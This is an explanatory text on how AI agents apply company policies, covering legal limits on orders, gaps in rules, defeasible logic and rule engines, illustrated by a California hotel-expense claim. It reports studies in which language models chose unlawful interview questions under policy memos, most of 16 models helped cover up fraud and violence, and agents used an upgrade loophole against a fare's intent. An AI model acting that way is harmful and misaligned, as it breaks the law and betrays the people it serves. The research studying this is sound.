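An addendum helps only if the AI finds it and applies it to the right people. A search for "hotel cap" may return the group policy without the California addendum, so software should supply both whenever the employee works in California. It should take the location from the employee's current record, because someone who moves from Texas to California and works from home may need different rules from the first day, even with the same employer and job. Someone should also be responsible for checking the addendum when the law changes.

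### The case for putting the law above the company's orders

Someone who acts on another's behalf generally has a duty to obey only lawful instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) bases part of its argument for AI agents that refuse illegal orders on this principle of agency law. An employee who breaks the law on a manager's orders can be personally liable, and so has a reason to refuse. An AI has no comparable reason unless its developers design it to follow the law. A company that replaced its clerks with an AI that obeyed every instruction would lose this safeguard, which agency law assumes is in place.

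O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that companies must be law-abiding by design. US states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally make a company break the law breach their duty of good faith. So an AI that declines to carry out an unlawful policy isn't disloyal to the company, because the manager who issued the policy had no authority to commit the company to breaking the law.

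When an AI decides which orders to refuse, the law may be a better guide than its own moral views, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Democratic institutions create much of the law, its sources are well known, and courts can settle disagreements about what it means. These advantages matter to a company because it can check an AI's legal objection against a statute but would find it hard to check a moral one.

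The strongest form of the proposal applies to government and other high-stakes uses. The 2025 article is less definite about what the law should require of private companies' AI. A company can still adopt the principle voluntarily, and has a practical reason to, since it may have to pay for violations its AI commits.

### How models respond to unlawful company policies

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether 18 language models would follow a company policy that pushed them toward illegal interview questions. Each model chose 25 questions from a list of 200, 50 of them unlawful under US federal law. The researchers varied the job and added pressures, including a request from a hiring manager, an internal policy that made certain personal topics mandatory, and a demand from an insurance company.

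When the models saw only details of the job, at most 6.6% of any model's choices were unlawful. When they saw the policy memo, six of the 18 models exceeded 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning mode turned off, went from 0% to 63.4%. Random choices would have produced 25%, so the model was actively selecting the questions the policy called for.

When human resources professionals did the same task, their unlawful choices rose from 1.2% without the memo to 11.6% with it, and nine models did worse. The policy and insurance memos influenced models more than managers' personal requests did. This is a particular concern for an AI that works from a policy library, where every instruction looks official.

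Telling the models to obey the law helped:

| Instruction added | Approximate length | Median fall in unlawful choices under the policy memo |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder to follow employment law | 13 tokens (word fragments) | 5.7 percentage points |
| Detailed instruction naming the relevant laws | 93 tokens | 10.6 points |
| Excerpts from the laws themselves | 1,700 tokens | 10.9 points |

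The full text added little, which suggests that most models already knew the law but didn't apply it when a policy conflicted with it. The earlier tests on old and new Chinese law showed a similar gap between knowing a rule and applying it. A company can narrow the gap by naming the main laws in the AI's instructions, though some models still chose unlawful questions after reading them.

Some of the illegal questions that models chose most often sounded practical, such as "What are your childcare arrangements?" An AI may therefore be more likely to miss a violation that looks like ordinary business.

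Newer models often did better. Under the insurance memo, unlawful choices fell from 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.6% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed no measurable increase under any kind of pressure. The study didn't include the models released in autumn 2026. The models it tested also only chose questions from a list, so the results may differ for an AI that conducts whole interviews.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a more extreme test. Researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, then instructed them to help cover up crimes, including fraud and violence. Twelve models followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so consistently. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. These crimes were far more obvious than an improper interview question, so uncertainty about the law can't explain all the failures.

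An AI can also break the law when nobody has asked it to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives agents harmless requests that could lead them to act unlawfully under EU law, then checks their tool use against a list of legal requirements. A company should check its AI's actions as well as the wording of its policies.

### Objections to an AI that judges legality

Even lawyers often disagree about what the law requires. For HireWatch, three attorneys reviewed each of the 50 questions that the researchers had classified as unlawful. All three agreed with the classification for only 32, although the researchers had chosen questions with a clear basis in federal sources. Some of the disagreement was about whether asking a question is itself a violation or only evidence of intent to discriminate.

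O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways an AI could reason about unclear law. It could rely on its own reading, but then it might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which would tie its judgment to a recognized authority. However, some questions never reach a court, and the AI would have to ignore improper ways of winning a case, such as hiding evidence.

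An AI could also apply the wrong jurisdiction's law. HireWatch covers only federal law, so a model could get a perfect score and still break a state's rules. California, for instance, bars employers from asking applicants about their past salaries, while federal law has no general ban. An AI could also refuse a lawful request in Texas because of a California rule.

An AI also lacks a court's procedures and authority. It usually hears only one side, and it may not know the company's reason for adopting a rule, which can decide a case under *Stericycle*. The report on the 2025 workshop raises the question of whether an AI should interpret laws by their wording or their purpose. It also warns that automatic compliance could enforce laws more strictly than legislators ever expected. If thousands of companies use the same model, one mistaken interpretation could affect all of them.

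These are good reasons not to let an AI strike down policies or settle doubtful legal questions, but much weaker reasons for it to carry out a plainly illegal instruction. A payroll clerk doesn't need to be a judge to refuse to falsify tax records. The AI's response should therefore depend on how clear the violation is.

### Clear and arguable violations

An AI can treat a violation as clear if all of these conditions hold:

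- A statute, regulation or binding decision covers the specific act.
- That law is in force and applies to the people and place involved.
- The AI knows the facts on which the answer depends.
- The answer doesn't require weighing competing interests, and no equally authoritative source contradicts it.

A policy requiring US interviewers to ask applicants "Do you have a heart condition?" meets these conditions for an ordinary employer of 50 people. A ban on negative comments about the company is an arguable violation that doesn't meet them, because its legality depends on how employees would read it and why the employer needs it.

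| Legal position | What the AI should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The law clearly forbids the act | Decline the act and continue with the lawful part of the task | Draft the separation agreement without the award waiver |
| The law clearly sets a higher minimum | Apply the minimum | Give a full-time employee in Britain 28 days of paid leave, including public holidays, when the handbook grants 25 |
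| The violation is arguable, or two countries' laws conflict | Hold the disputed step and refer it to counsel | Delay a warning letter to an employee who criticized the company online |

When the AI declines to do something, it should explain what it left out and why. If it silently deleted the waiver from a contract, the template would still contain the waiver, and the next person might use that template. A manager's insistence doesn't make a clear violation lawful. In one HireWatch memo, a senior executive acknowledged the hiring guidelines but still asked for an assessment of the whole candidate, which shows only that the executive knew about the guidelines.

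If paying a legal minimum would exceed the AI's spending authority, the AI should prepare the payment and ask someone to approve it, unless the company has authorized such payments in advance. The AI should also report the policy for correction, because other employees may have received too little.

If it's arguable whether the policy breaks the law, the AI should hold only the disputed part of the task. For example, a question about one allowance shouldn't delay an employee's entire paycheck. The AI should refer the question to a lawyer as well as the policy owner, since the owner can change the policy but can't waive the law. The referral should include the relevant text of the policy and the law, the facts and any deadline. If the lawyer then explains why the policy is lawful, the AI can normally follow it.

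### The hotel claim

The salesperson works in California, so section 2802 may require the company to pay more than its own cap. Version 3 of the expense policy allows $500 of the $580 cost, which leaves $80 in dispute. The law clearly requires the company to reimburse necessary expenses, but whether a $290 room was necessary depends on the facts.

The AI should find out whether the company sent the salesperson to the fair, and what suitable rooms nearby cost on 20 September. If nothing suitable was available for less than $290, the company owes the full $580. If a reasonable room cost $240, the $500 is probably enough. If the cheapest suitable room cost $270, the company may owe $540. The sales addendum and the finance FAQ don't bind the company, but their figures of $320 and $300 are some evidence that rooms at trade fairs often cost more than the cap.

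The choice between versions 3 and 4 also matters less now, because if the full cost was necessary, the company owes $580 whichever cap applies, with or without the finance director's approval of the addendum.

For now, the AI should pay the undisputed $500 and refer the remaining $80 to counsel and the finance director with the evidence on room prices. They may well decide to pay it, because an employee who wins such a claim in court can also recover interest and attorney's fees.

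## Handling cases that no policy covers

An AI may find the binding policies, check them against the law, and still have a gap because they don't answer the question. But people also call a case a gap when they dislike the answer, or when the organization left the matter open on purpose. The AI therefore has to check that a gap exists before it tries to fill it.

### Finding gaps with a table

The legal philosophers Alchourrón and Bulygin, who defended the later-rule maxim, also devised a method for finding gaps. Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, explains that they define a gap in terms of the properties that the rule-maker treated as relevant. The method has four steps:

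1. List those properties.
2. Write out every combination of them.
3. Enter the answer that the rules give for each combination.
4. Look for combinations with no answer.

Suppose a company has three rules on taking laptops abroad:

- On business trips to countries on an approved list, staff may take their laptop.
- On personal trips to countries on the list, staff may take it only if it holds no client data.
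- Staff may not take a laptop that holds client data to any other country.

These rules depend on three yes-or-no properties, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases:

| Business trip? | Client data? | Country on the list? | May staff take the laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No answer |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
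| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | No answer |

The rules don't cover taking a laptop without client data to an unlisted country, whether for business or pleasure. A contradiction would also show up in the table, as a row with two incompatible answers.

Legislators leave gaps like this too. Argentina's civil code once had rules for when someone who acquired land from a non-owner had to return it to the owner. The rules depended on whether the seller had acted in good faith, whether the buyer had, and whether the buyer had paid. They covered various combinations of these conditions, but not the one in which the buyer had paid and both sides had acted in good faith.

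A rule can also leave part of a question unanswered. For example, a rule that finance staff "may give auditors the payroll file" permits them to hand it over but doesn't settle whether they may refuse.

Each extra property doubles the number of cases, so ten properties produce 1,024. Software can fill in a table of that size, but a person should check that the list of properties is right.

### Deliberate silence and unwelcome answers

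Some cases have no rule because nobody wanted one. Navarro (2018), in *The Uncertain Limits of Law*, distinguishes conduct that is irrelevant to the law, such as choosing where to go on vacation, from conduct that lawmakers intentionally leave to individuals. Many legal philosophers think telling a gap from other unregulated cases takes a value judgment. An AI can at least look for evidence of what the company intended. One empty row in a table of answers suggests an oversight, as with the laptops. If a company has no rules on a subject, such as how staff decorate their desks, it probably meant to leave the matter to them.

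In other cases the rules do give an answer, but someone thinks it is wrong because the rule-maker overlooked a relevant property. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an axiological gap, meaning a gap in values. In their example, a German case from 1927, a doctor had performed an abortion to save the life of a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The criminal code punished abortion without exceptions, but the court found a gap in it and acquitted the doctor by extending an article on emergencies. Alchourrón and Bulygin think there was no true gap. The emergency article covered only danger to the person acting or a relative, so the code gave a clear answer that the court considered unjust.

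Sometimes the rule-maker would clearly have agreed to an exception. Rodríguez mentions a Bologna law that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. The jurist Pufendorf read it as not applying to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed there. But it is usually hard to prove what a rule-maker would have decided, so lawyers can present their own values as the rule-maker's intention, and an AI can do the same. If an employee argues that the ban on client data on laptops shouldn't apply to hers because it is encrypted, the AI should apply the ban and pass her argument to the policy owner.

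Guastini (2020), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, argues that the same rules may have a gap on one interpretation and none on another. For example, if a laptop counts as "holding" client data whenever it can open client files over the internet, the ban covers nearly every laptop, and the two empty rows hardly matter.

The answer may also exist outside the policy's text. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes a method for finding unwritten norms in court decisions and legal literature, which often contain solutions for gaps. In a company, the equivalent sources are the policy owner's earlier rulings. Navarro notes that legal systems also treat some rules made elsewhere as binding, such as contracts and customs. A company may likewise require staff to follow a client's safety rules on the client's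 premises. An AI should check these sources before it reports a gap.

### Five ways to close a gap

Suppose an employee wants to take a laptop with no client data on a business trip to a country that the organization's policies don't list. There are five common ways to decide the case.

The most familiar default is that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, so an employee may take a laptop if no rule forbids it. Kelsen thought this principle held in every legal system and made gaps impossible. Alchourrón and Bulygin objected, as Rodríguez explains, that "permitted" has two meanings. In the weak sense, it means only that no rule forbids the act, which makes the principle true by definition but doesn't fill the gap. In the strong sense, it means that a rule allows the act, and this follows only if the system has a rule permitting everything it doesn't forbid. A company that wants this default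 therefore has to adopt such a rule. Otherwise, an AI should tell the employee that it found no rule against taking the laptop, not that the company allows it.

Allowing whatever no policy forbids suits employees because no company can list everything they may do, and they often know when something unwritten would cause trouble. This default is riskier for an AI's own actions, because an AI connected to a payment system, for example, can do many things that nobody thought to forbid, and it can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

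The opposite principle is that an agent may do only what someone has authorized, so the employee must leave the laptop at home. Companies sensibly apply this principle to employees who sign contracts or spend money, but staff who needed permission for everything would get little done. For an AI, it is the better default for payments, deletions and promises to customers, though the AI will turn down some harmless requests. The legal scholar Tony Honoré warned that gap-filling rules could make a legal system "complete but inflexible". Navarro doubts this, because judges in a complete system may still have the power to change its answers. A company can likewise let a person authorize what the AI may not do alone.

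Reasoning by analogy means finding the most similar case that already has an answer and asking whether the reason for that answer also applies to the new one. Here, two cases are equally close: the same trip to a listed country, which is allowed, and the same trip with client data, which is forbidden. The choice depends on whether the country or the data matters more, which an experienced employee may know. An AI can find similar cases quickly, but it can also write a persuasive analogy for either answer, so it should look for the closest case on each side.

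Another method is to infer that anything missing from a list is excluded. The company lists the countries where staff may take laptops, so perhaps they may not take them anywhere else. But the rule for other countries bans only laptops with client data, which suggests that laptops without client data are allowed there. Both inferences assume that the author chose every word carefully. They are safer when the text contains "only" than when it contains "such as" or "including". An employee may know from practice whether a list is complete, but an AI often has only the wording.

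The last method is to decide by the policy's purpose. If the laptop policy exists only to protect client data, the employee may take the laptop, but if it also exists to keep border officials from copying the company's software, the employee should leave it behind. Purpose is often the best guide for employees, who may know why the company adopted a rule. An AI should rely on a purpose stated in the policy or its approval record, because it can easily invent a plausible one.

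When no policy covers a case, an AI can start with the stated purpose of the relevant policy and check the result against the closest cases that are covered. It should infer that something is excluded from a list only if the list looks complete. If the answer is still doubtful, the default should depend on who will act. The AI can tell employees that it found no rule against something they want to do, but it should not take a consequential action itself without authority. Either way, it should explain that no policy covered the case, so that nobody mistakes its inference for a rule.

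### An audit of two customer-service policies

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for gaps in two of the policies in τ²-bench, the test of customer-service agents mentioned earlier. Cao, who works for the travel technology company Amadeus, defines a loophole as a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text. The definition includes ambiguous wording as well as missing rules. Cao asked four questions about each clause:

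- Scope: does the clause cover this situation?
- Boundary: does it cover the edge cases?
- Composition: is it clear how the clause combines with others?
- Assumption: does it depend on something the policy doesn't state?

The audit found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the retailer's. Cao sorts loopholes into five kinds:

| Kind | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: the policy doesn't cover the situation | Whether a customer may cancel and rebook to get around a ban on changes | 4 |
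| Missing edge case: a clause covers the subject but omits a boundary | Whether a customer with a delayed flight gets compensation without changing or canceling the booking | 6 |
| Implicit precondition: a rule depends on an undefined concept | When the "last 24 hrs" for a free cancellation begins | 4 |
| Unclear combination: each rule is clear, but not whether people may use them in sequence | Whether a customer may upgrade a ticket and then change the flight | 3 |
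| Conflicting clauses: two clear rules give contradictory answers | Whether a limit on insurance restricts cancellations or only refunds | 0 |

Cao excluded the only candidate for the last kind because the benchmark's expected answer was wrong on any reading of the policy.

Cao found all the loopholes from the text, with help from AI, before examining any test results. Cao then checked whether they affected how agents behaved. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. When an agent failed, Cao checked whether it had relied on an ambiguous clause and whether a competent person could have made the same decision. Five loopholes met these conditions, and they affected seven of the 50 airline tasks.

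| Model | Success on the 7 affected tasks | Success on the other 43 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 32.4 points |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 5.4 points |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 5.0 points |
| Average | 37% | 51% | 14 points |

GPT-5 was the best model on the other tasks but lost the most on these seven. Cao argues that if the seven were simply harder, the strongest model should have lost the least. Results were also less consistent, varying about 1.6 times as much when a model repeated one of the seven tasks as when it repeated one of the others.

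In one run, GPT-5 failed despite a defensible reading of the policy. The airline's agents may offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that the customer had to change or cancel first, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for the expected amount, $150. The run scored zero because the benchmark's expected outcome was the certificate without the change.

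The size of the effect is uncertain. Only seven tasks were affected, and the method of finding them favored tasks that agents had failed. At least seven of Kimi's 28 runs on them ended because of tool errors or missing data, which had nothing to do with reading the policy. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as ambiguous. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned-up version of the earlier τ-bench treats certificates issued without the required preconditions as mistakes in the answer key. On that view, the compensation clause is clear and GPT-5 read it correctly.

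### Why the retail agents were unaffected

The loopholes in the retail policy did not affect any tasks. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after changing its items. But the change moves the order out of "pending" status, and the software then rejects further edits, so an agent never gets to decide.

The airline's software does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to decide. Cao suggests that loopholes cause trouble when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. That is plausible, but the airline had both the more complex policy and the weaker checks, so we can't tell from two domains how much each contributed.

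A company can close some policy gaps by building limits into its software. However, a programmer then decides what the policy left open, perhaps without realizing it. The policy owner should confirm that decision and add it to the policy.

### The basic-economy ticket

One airline policy has a loophole for basic economy, the cheapest kind of ticket. The policy bans changes to the flights on these tickets, but it lets customers with any kind of ticket move to a different cabin on the same flights. Since economy tickets allow flight changes, a customer could pay to upgrade from basic economy to economy, then change the flight.

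The policy allows the upgrade and the flight change separately, but no clause allows or bars doing one after the other. It doesn't specify whether a ticket keeps its basic-economy restrictions after an upgrade. The flight change is forbidden if the restrictions remain, but allowed if the customer now has an ordinary economy ticket.

The benchmark's answer key accepted the upgrade route in one task and rejected it in another. In the first, a customer wanted a nonstop flight on the same day, and the expected answer was to upgrade and then change the flight. All three models identified this route, but Kimi concluded that the restriction still applied after the upgrade and refused. In the second, a customer with a family emergency asked for a refund and a new date, and the expected answer was to refuse. GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade route in one run and failed.

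Anthropic noticed the same behavior in Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and described it differently in two documents. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, praises the upgrade route as "insightful (and legitimate)". The model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety, treats it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that report, defends the behavior unless someone has explicitly told the model to follow the spirit of the rules.

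The purpose of the restriction may support a narrower answer, which is to allow the change only if the customer keeps the upgrade. Airlines presumably restrict cheap tickets so that customers who want flexibility will pay more, and a customer who buys an upgrade and keeps it has paid more. But the system card also says that the model sometimes moved the customer back to a cheaper cabin after changing the flight, which would defeat that purpose. This is a guess about why the airline made the rule, and an agent with access to bookings shouldn't act on it without authority.

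### Changing the policy instead of each case

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a revised version in 2026. In its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, the company credits outside audits and contributors, including Anthropic, with many of the corrections. According to Cao, the revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones, but left the policy text unchanged.

The revision kept opposite answers for the two upgrade tasks, even though the same clause applies to both. In one, the simulated customer now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, and the agent should comply. In the other, the customer refuses any upgrade, so the agent should turn down the flight change. The same question would come up in a new task if the customer would accept an upgrade but hadn't thought of it.

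Cao's alternative is to add a sentence to the policy that stops agents from suggesting an upgrade as a way around the restrictions unless the customer explicitly asks for one. This rule fits both revised tasks, so their answers don't strictly contradict each other, but it would favor customers who already know that upgrading gets around the restrictions. A real airline would do better to decide whether the restrictions still apply after an upgrade, for example with "A ticket bought in basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade."

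Anthropic has some direct evidence that clearer wording works. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic stated explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent any route to a flight change. An AI that finds a gap in a company's policies should therefore get an answer for the case at hand and also draft the missing sentence for the policy owner.

Cao's audit covers one benchmark and two invented businesses, and newer models may read these clauses differently. But however well they reason, they would still have to choose between readings that the text allows.

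### The hotel claim

The expense policy has a true gap, which a table of booking and stay dates makes visible:

| Room booked | Stay | Version that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 October | Before 1 October | Version 3 |
| Before 1 October | On or after 1 October | No answer |
| On or after 1 October | On or after 1 October | Version 4 |

The salesperson's claim falls in the middle row. The principle "Whatever is not forbidden is permitted" doesn't help, because both versions cap the payment and the principle doesn't determine which cap applies. The AI has already filled this gap provisionally by using version 3.

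Version 3 caps every room, so the missing exception for trade fairs is not a gap. The company's rules still provide for $500, even if the salesperson thinks higher prices at trade fairs should count.

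## Writing policies and their priorities in formal logic

A language model that applies policies by reading them may answer the same question differently on different days. A company can instead write its rules, and the priorities between them, in a formal logic and have software derive each answer. Ordinary logic can show that two rules conflict, as in the scans for contradictions, but it can't determine what follows when they do.

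### Why ordinary logic fails

In ordinary logic, a contradiction proves everything. Suppose a reception guide lets visitors use the office Wi-Fi and a security policy forbids it. These two rules prove that every employee gets a bonus:

1. Visitors may use the Wi-Fi (reception guide).
2. So either visitors may use the Wi-Fi or every employee gets a bonus, because "A or B" is true whenever A is.
3. Visitors may not use the Wi-Fi (security policy).
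4. So every employee gets a bonus, because line 3 rules out the other half of line 2.

One conflict anywhere in a policy library would therefore make all its conclusions worthless.

Ordinary logic is also monotonic, which means that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. If all visitors need an escort, then Dana, a visitor, needs one. Suppose Dana has a security clearance, and the policy adds the rule "visitors with a security clearance need no escort". It now follows both that she needs an escort and that she doesn't. Whoever writes the policy could limit the general rule to visitors without a clearance, but would have to rewrite it again for every later exception.

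### Defeasible logic

The American philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic for rules that have exceptions. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, list its five parts. The examples here concern paying an invoice, and ¬ means "not":

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | States something that is always true | The invoice is in euros |
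| Strict rule (→) | Allows no exceptions | in euros → in foreign currency |
| Defeasible rule (⇒) | Holds unless a contrary rule defeats it | manager approved ⇒ pay |
| Defeater (⇝) | Blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite | amount disputed ⇝ ¬pay |
| Superiority relation (>) | Ranks two conflicting rules | The rule "supplier suspended ⇒ ¬pay" prevails over "manager approved ⇒ pay" |

A dispute over the amount is a defeater because it is a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that the company owes nothing.

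The logic accepts a conclusion q if the facts and strict rules alone prove it. Otherwise, q has to pass three tests:

1. The facts and strict rules don't prove ¬q.
2. At least one strict or defeasible rule for q applies, meaning that the logic has proved all its conditions.
3. Every rule for ¬q either has a condition that fails or loses to a stronger rule for q that applies.

In symbols, +Δ means "provable from facts and strict rules alone" and +∂ means "provable when defeasible rules count too". A minus sign means that the logic has shown there is no such proof. A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r, R[q] is the set of rules that conclude q, and Rsd[q] is the same set without defeaters. Then +∂q holds if +Δq holds, or if all of these do:

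−Δ¬q

∃r ∈ Rsd[q] such that ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a

∀s ∈ R[¬q]: either ∃a ∈ A(s) with −∂a, or ∃t ∈ Rsd[q] with t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The stronger rule t doesn't have to be the same as r, so different rules can defeat different objections to the same conclusion. One rule for paying an invoice might defeat an objection about the budget while another defeats an objection about missing paperwork. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) calls this team defeat, and describes stricter versions of the logic in which a single rule must defeat every objection.

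The calculation is fast because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, at least for rules without variables (*Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*).

### The hotel claim with and without a priority

Suppose for now that version 4 of the expense policy (document B) governs the hotel claim. Its cap and the sales addendum's (document C) become two defeasible rules:

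b: hotel night ⇒ cap of $220

c: hotel night, sales team, trade fair ⇒ cap of $320

All the conditions are facts. A night can have only one cap, so the encoding treats the two caps as opposites. Document F, the rule on policies, gives the priority b > c because the finance director's approval for C is not on file.

Without that priority, the logic can't prove the $220 cap, because rule b applies but so does c, and no stronger rule defeats c. It can't prove the $320 cap either, for the same reason.

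With b > c, the $220 cap passes all three tests, because b applies and defeats the only rule against it. The $320 cap still fails. The company would pay $440 for the two nights.

The result without the priority is useful because it shows that a person has to decide between two applicable rules that nothing ranks. But the logic also yields neither cap when no rule applies, which is a gap. Software should therefore report which test failed as well as the missing conclusion. The finance director then has to decide which rule prevails if there is a conflict, or what the rule should be if there is a gap.

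### Blocking or propagating ambiguity

An undecided point can affect later conclusions. In an example from Governatori and Maher, two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict on whether a defendant was responsible for a crime. The law presumes that people are not guilty, but proof of responsibility overrides that presumption.

If the logic blocks ambiguity, it treats responsibility as unproved, and the presumption gives a verdict of not guilty. If it propagates ambiguity, the doubt about responsibility carries over to the verdict, which is left undecided. The choice matters more if another rule compensates people found innocent. Under blocking, the defendant would receive compensation although nobody had refuted the evidence of guilt, while under propagation the compensation would remain undecided. Governatori and Maher solve this by letting each condition have its own standard of proof.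 Compensation would then require innocence under the stricter, propagating standard, and a defendant who failed to meet it would get nothing.

An expense system could make a similar mistake if it has a fallback rule that rejects any hotel claim for which it can't establish a cap. If b and c conflict and neither has priority, blocking lets the fallback rule reject the claim, and nobody learns that two documents disagree. Propagating leaves the claim open, so a person sees it.

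Propagating ambiguity gives fewer answers. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* suggests that this may be preferable when a wrong conclusion has serious consequences. A company could reasonably propagate ambiguity for rejections, dismissals and large payments, and block it for decisions where a default does little harm, such as choosing a meeting room.

### Arguments that attack each other

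Argumentation theory reaches similar results by comparing whole arguments instead of single rules. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, represents a dispute as a graph whose points are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. Only the pattern of attacks matters, not the content of the arguments.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. To find the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments, start with the empty set and keep adding every argument that the current set defends. Three arguments cover the hotel claim:

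- B: the cap is $220, because version 4 sets it.
- C: the cap is $320, because the sales addendum sets it for trade fairs.
- F: the addendum has no force, because it lacks the approval that the rule on policies requires.

B and C attack each other, and F attacks C.

| Step | Accepted arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | |
| 1 | F | Nothing attacks F |
| 2 | F and B | Only C attacks B, and F attacks C |
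| 3 | F and B | The set defends nothing else, so the process stops |

The grounded extension is {F, B}, so the cap is $220. Without F, every argument would be attacked at step 1, and the extension would stay empty. This empty extension matches the logic's result when there is no priority.

Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other and can defend all their members. Without F, the preferred extensions are {B} and {C}, two coherent positions a person could choose between. Both support paying at least $440, so an AI could pay that much and ask only about the rest.

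### Arguing about priorities

So far, someone has had to enter each priority by hand, but people often disagree about which rule should take priority. Governatori and colleagues give the example of Charlie, an immigrant living in Italy who has an Italian parent and wants to join the Italian army. A 1992 law would let him join, but the army rejects him under the constitution. Both sides agree on the facts and on what each rule means, but the army argues that the higher-ranking rule prevails, while Charlie's lawyer argues that the more specific one does.

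The 1992 law is more specific because it expressly covers foreigners who join the army to obtain citizenship.

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor's *Argument-based extended logic programming with defeasible priorities* (1997) handles such disputes by having the system derive priorities from rules, as it does other conclusions. A proof is a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent, and an argument succeeds if its proponent can leave the opponent with no reply. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* similarly extends Dung's graphs with arguments for preferring one argument to another.

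This makes it possible to write document F and two of the legal maxims as rules about rules:

f: b is a group policy, c is a team document, c has no approval ⇒ b > c

s: c is more specific than b ⇒ c > b

l: b is later than c ⇒ b > c

These rules conflict with each other, so they need priorities of their own. The order suggested earlier for a company puts the rule favoring higher policies first, then the rule favoring more specific ones, then the rule favoring later ones, which gives f > s and s > l.

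The system also needs a presumption that C has no approval unless one is on file. While the presumption holds, f applies and defeats s, so b prevails and the cap is $220. If the approval is found, one of f's conditions fails. Rule s then defeats l, so c prevails and the cap rises to $320. Adding the approval to the known facts is enough to replace the old conclusion, so nobody has to rewrite a rule.

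If the company has never ranked s and l, finding the approval leaves both the priority and the cap undecided. But the question for the finance director can now be whether an approved exception still applies after a later general policy is issued. The answer would settle every case of this kind, not only the one about $320.

### Rule systems in use

Programmers have encoded laws since at least 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports that government-backed programs in New Zealand, France and Germany now use visual decision trees to model legislation. These trees grow quickly as exceptions accumulate, and people have to check large ones for consistency by hand.

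Commercial systems increasingly use language models to write the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks as a practical deployment of this approach. A language model translates a written policy into rules that a solver can check. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is testing its own system in a UK immigration pilot. The software prepares eligibility assessments, and solicitors make the decisions. The system rewrites exceptions as ordinary conditions for a solver instead of using defeasible logic.

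The company's tests show one reason to separate writing rules from running them. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about invented spacecraft rules with exceptions to exceptions. The researchers reran the seven failed questions ten times each, and the model got all 70 answers wrong. By April, most of these errors had disappeared under the same model name. A prompt warning about the problem reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

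Aethis's engine made no errors on the company's own questions, but that was almost guaranteed because the same formal rules defined the correct answers. It also beat three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, which is better evidence because LegalBench is an outside test.

### Pairing language models with rule engines

Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested this division of labor on a company's policy for non-disclosure agreements. Their system works in four steps:

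1. A language model rewrites each guideline as a precise rule, such as one that flags contracts allowing more than ten days to confirm oral disclosures in writing.
2. It breaks the rule into true-or-false questions, such as "Is the deadline ten days or less?"
3. For each contract, a model answers the questions from the relevant clauses.
4. A solver combines the answers and decides whether the contract breaks the rule.

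The company's legal team verified 475 decisions, covering 95 guidelines and five contracts. With GPT-4.1, PolicyGuard got 93.4% right, compared with 75.8% when the same model judged the contracts directly. Accuracy is a lenient measure here because marking everything compliant would have scored 86.5%. On F1, which combines precision and recall for violations, PolicyGuard scored 73.7 and direct prompting scored 42.2. PolicyGuard was also more consistent, with 92.1% of its decisions right in all ten repeated runs, compared with 69.1% for direct prompting.

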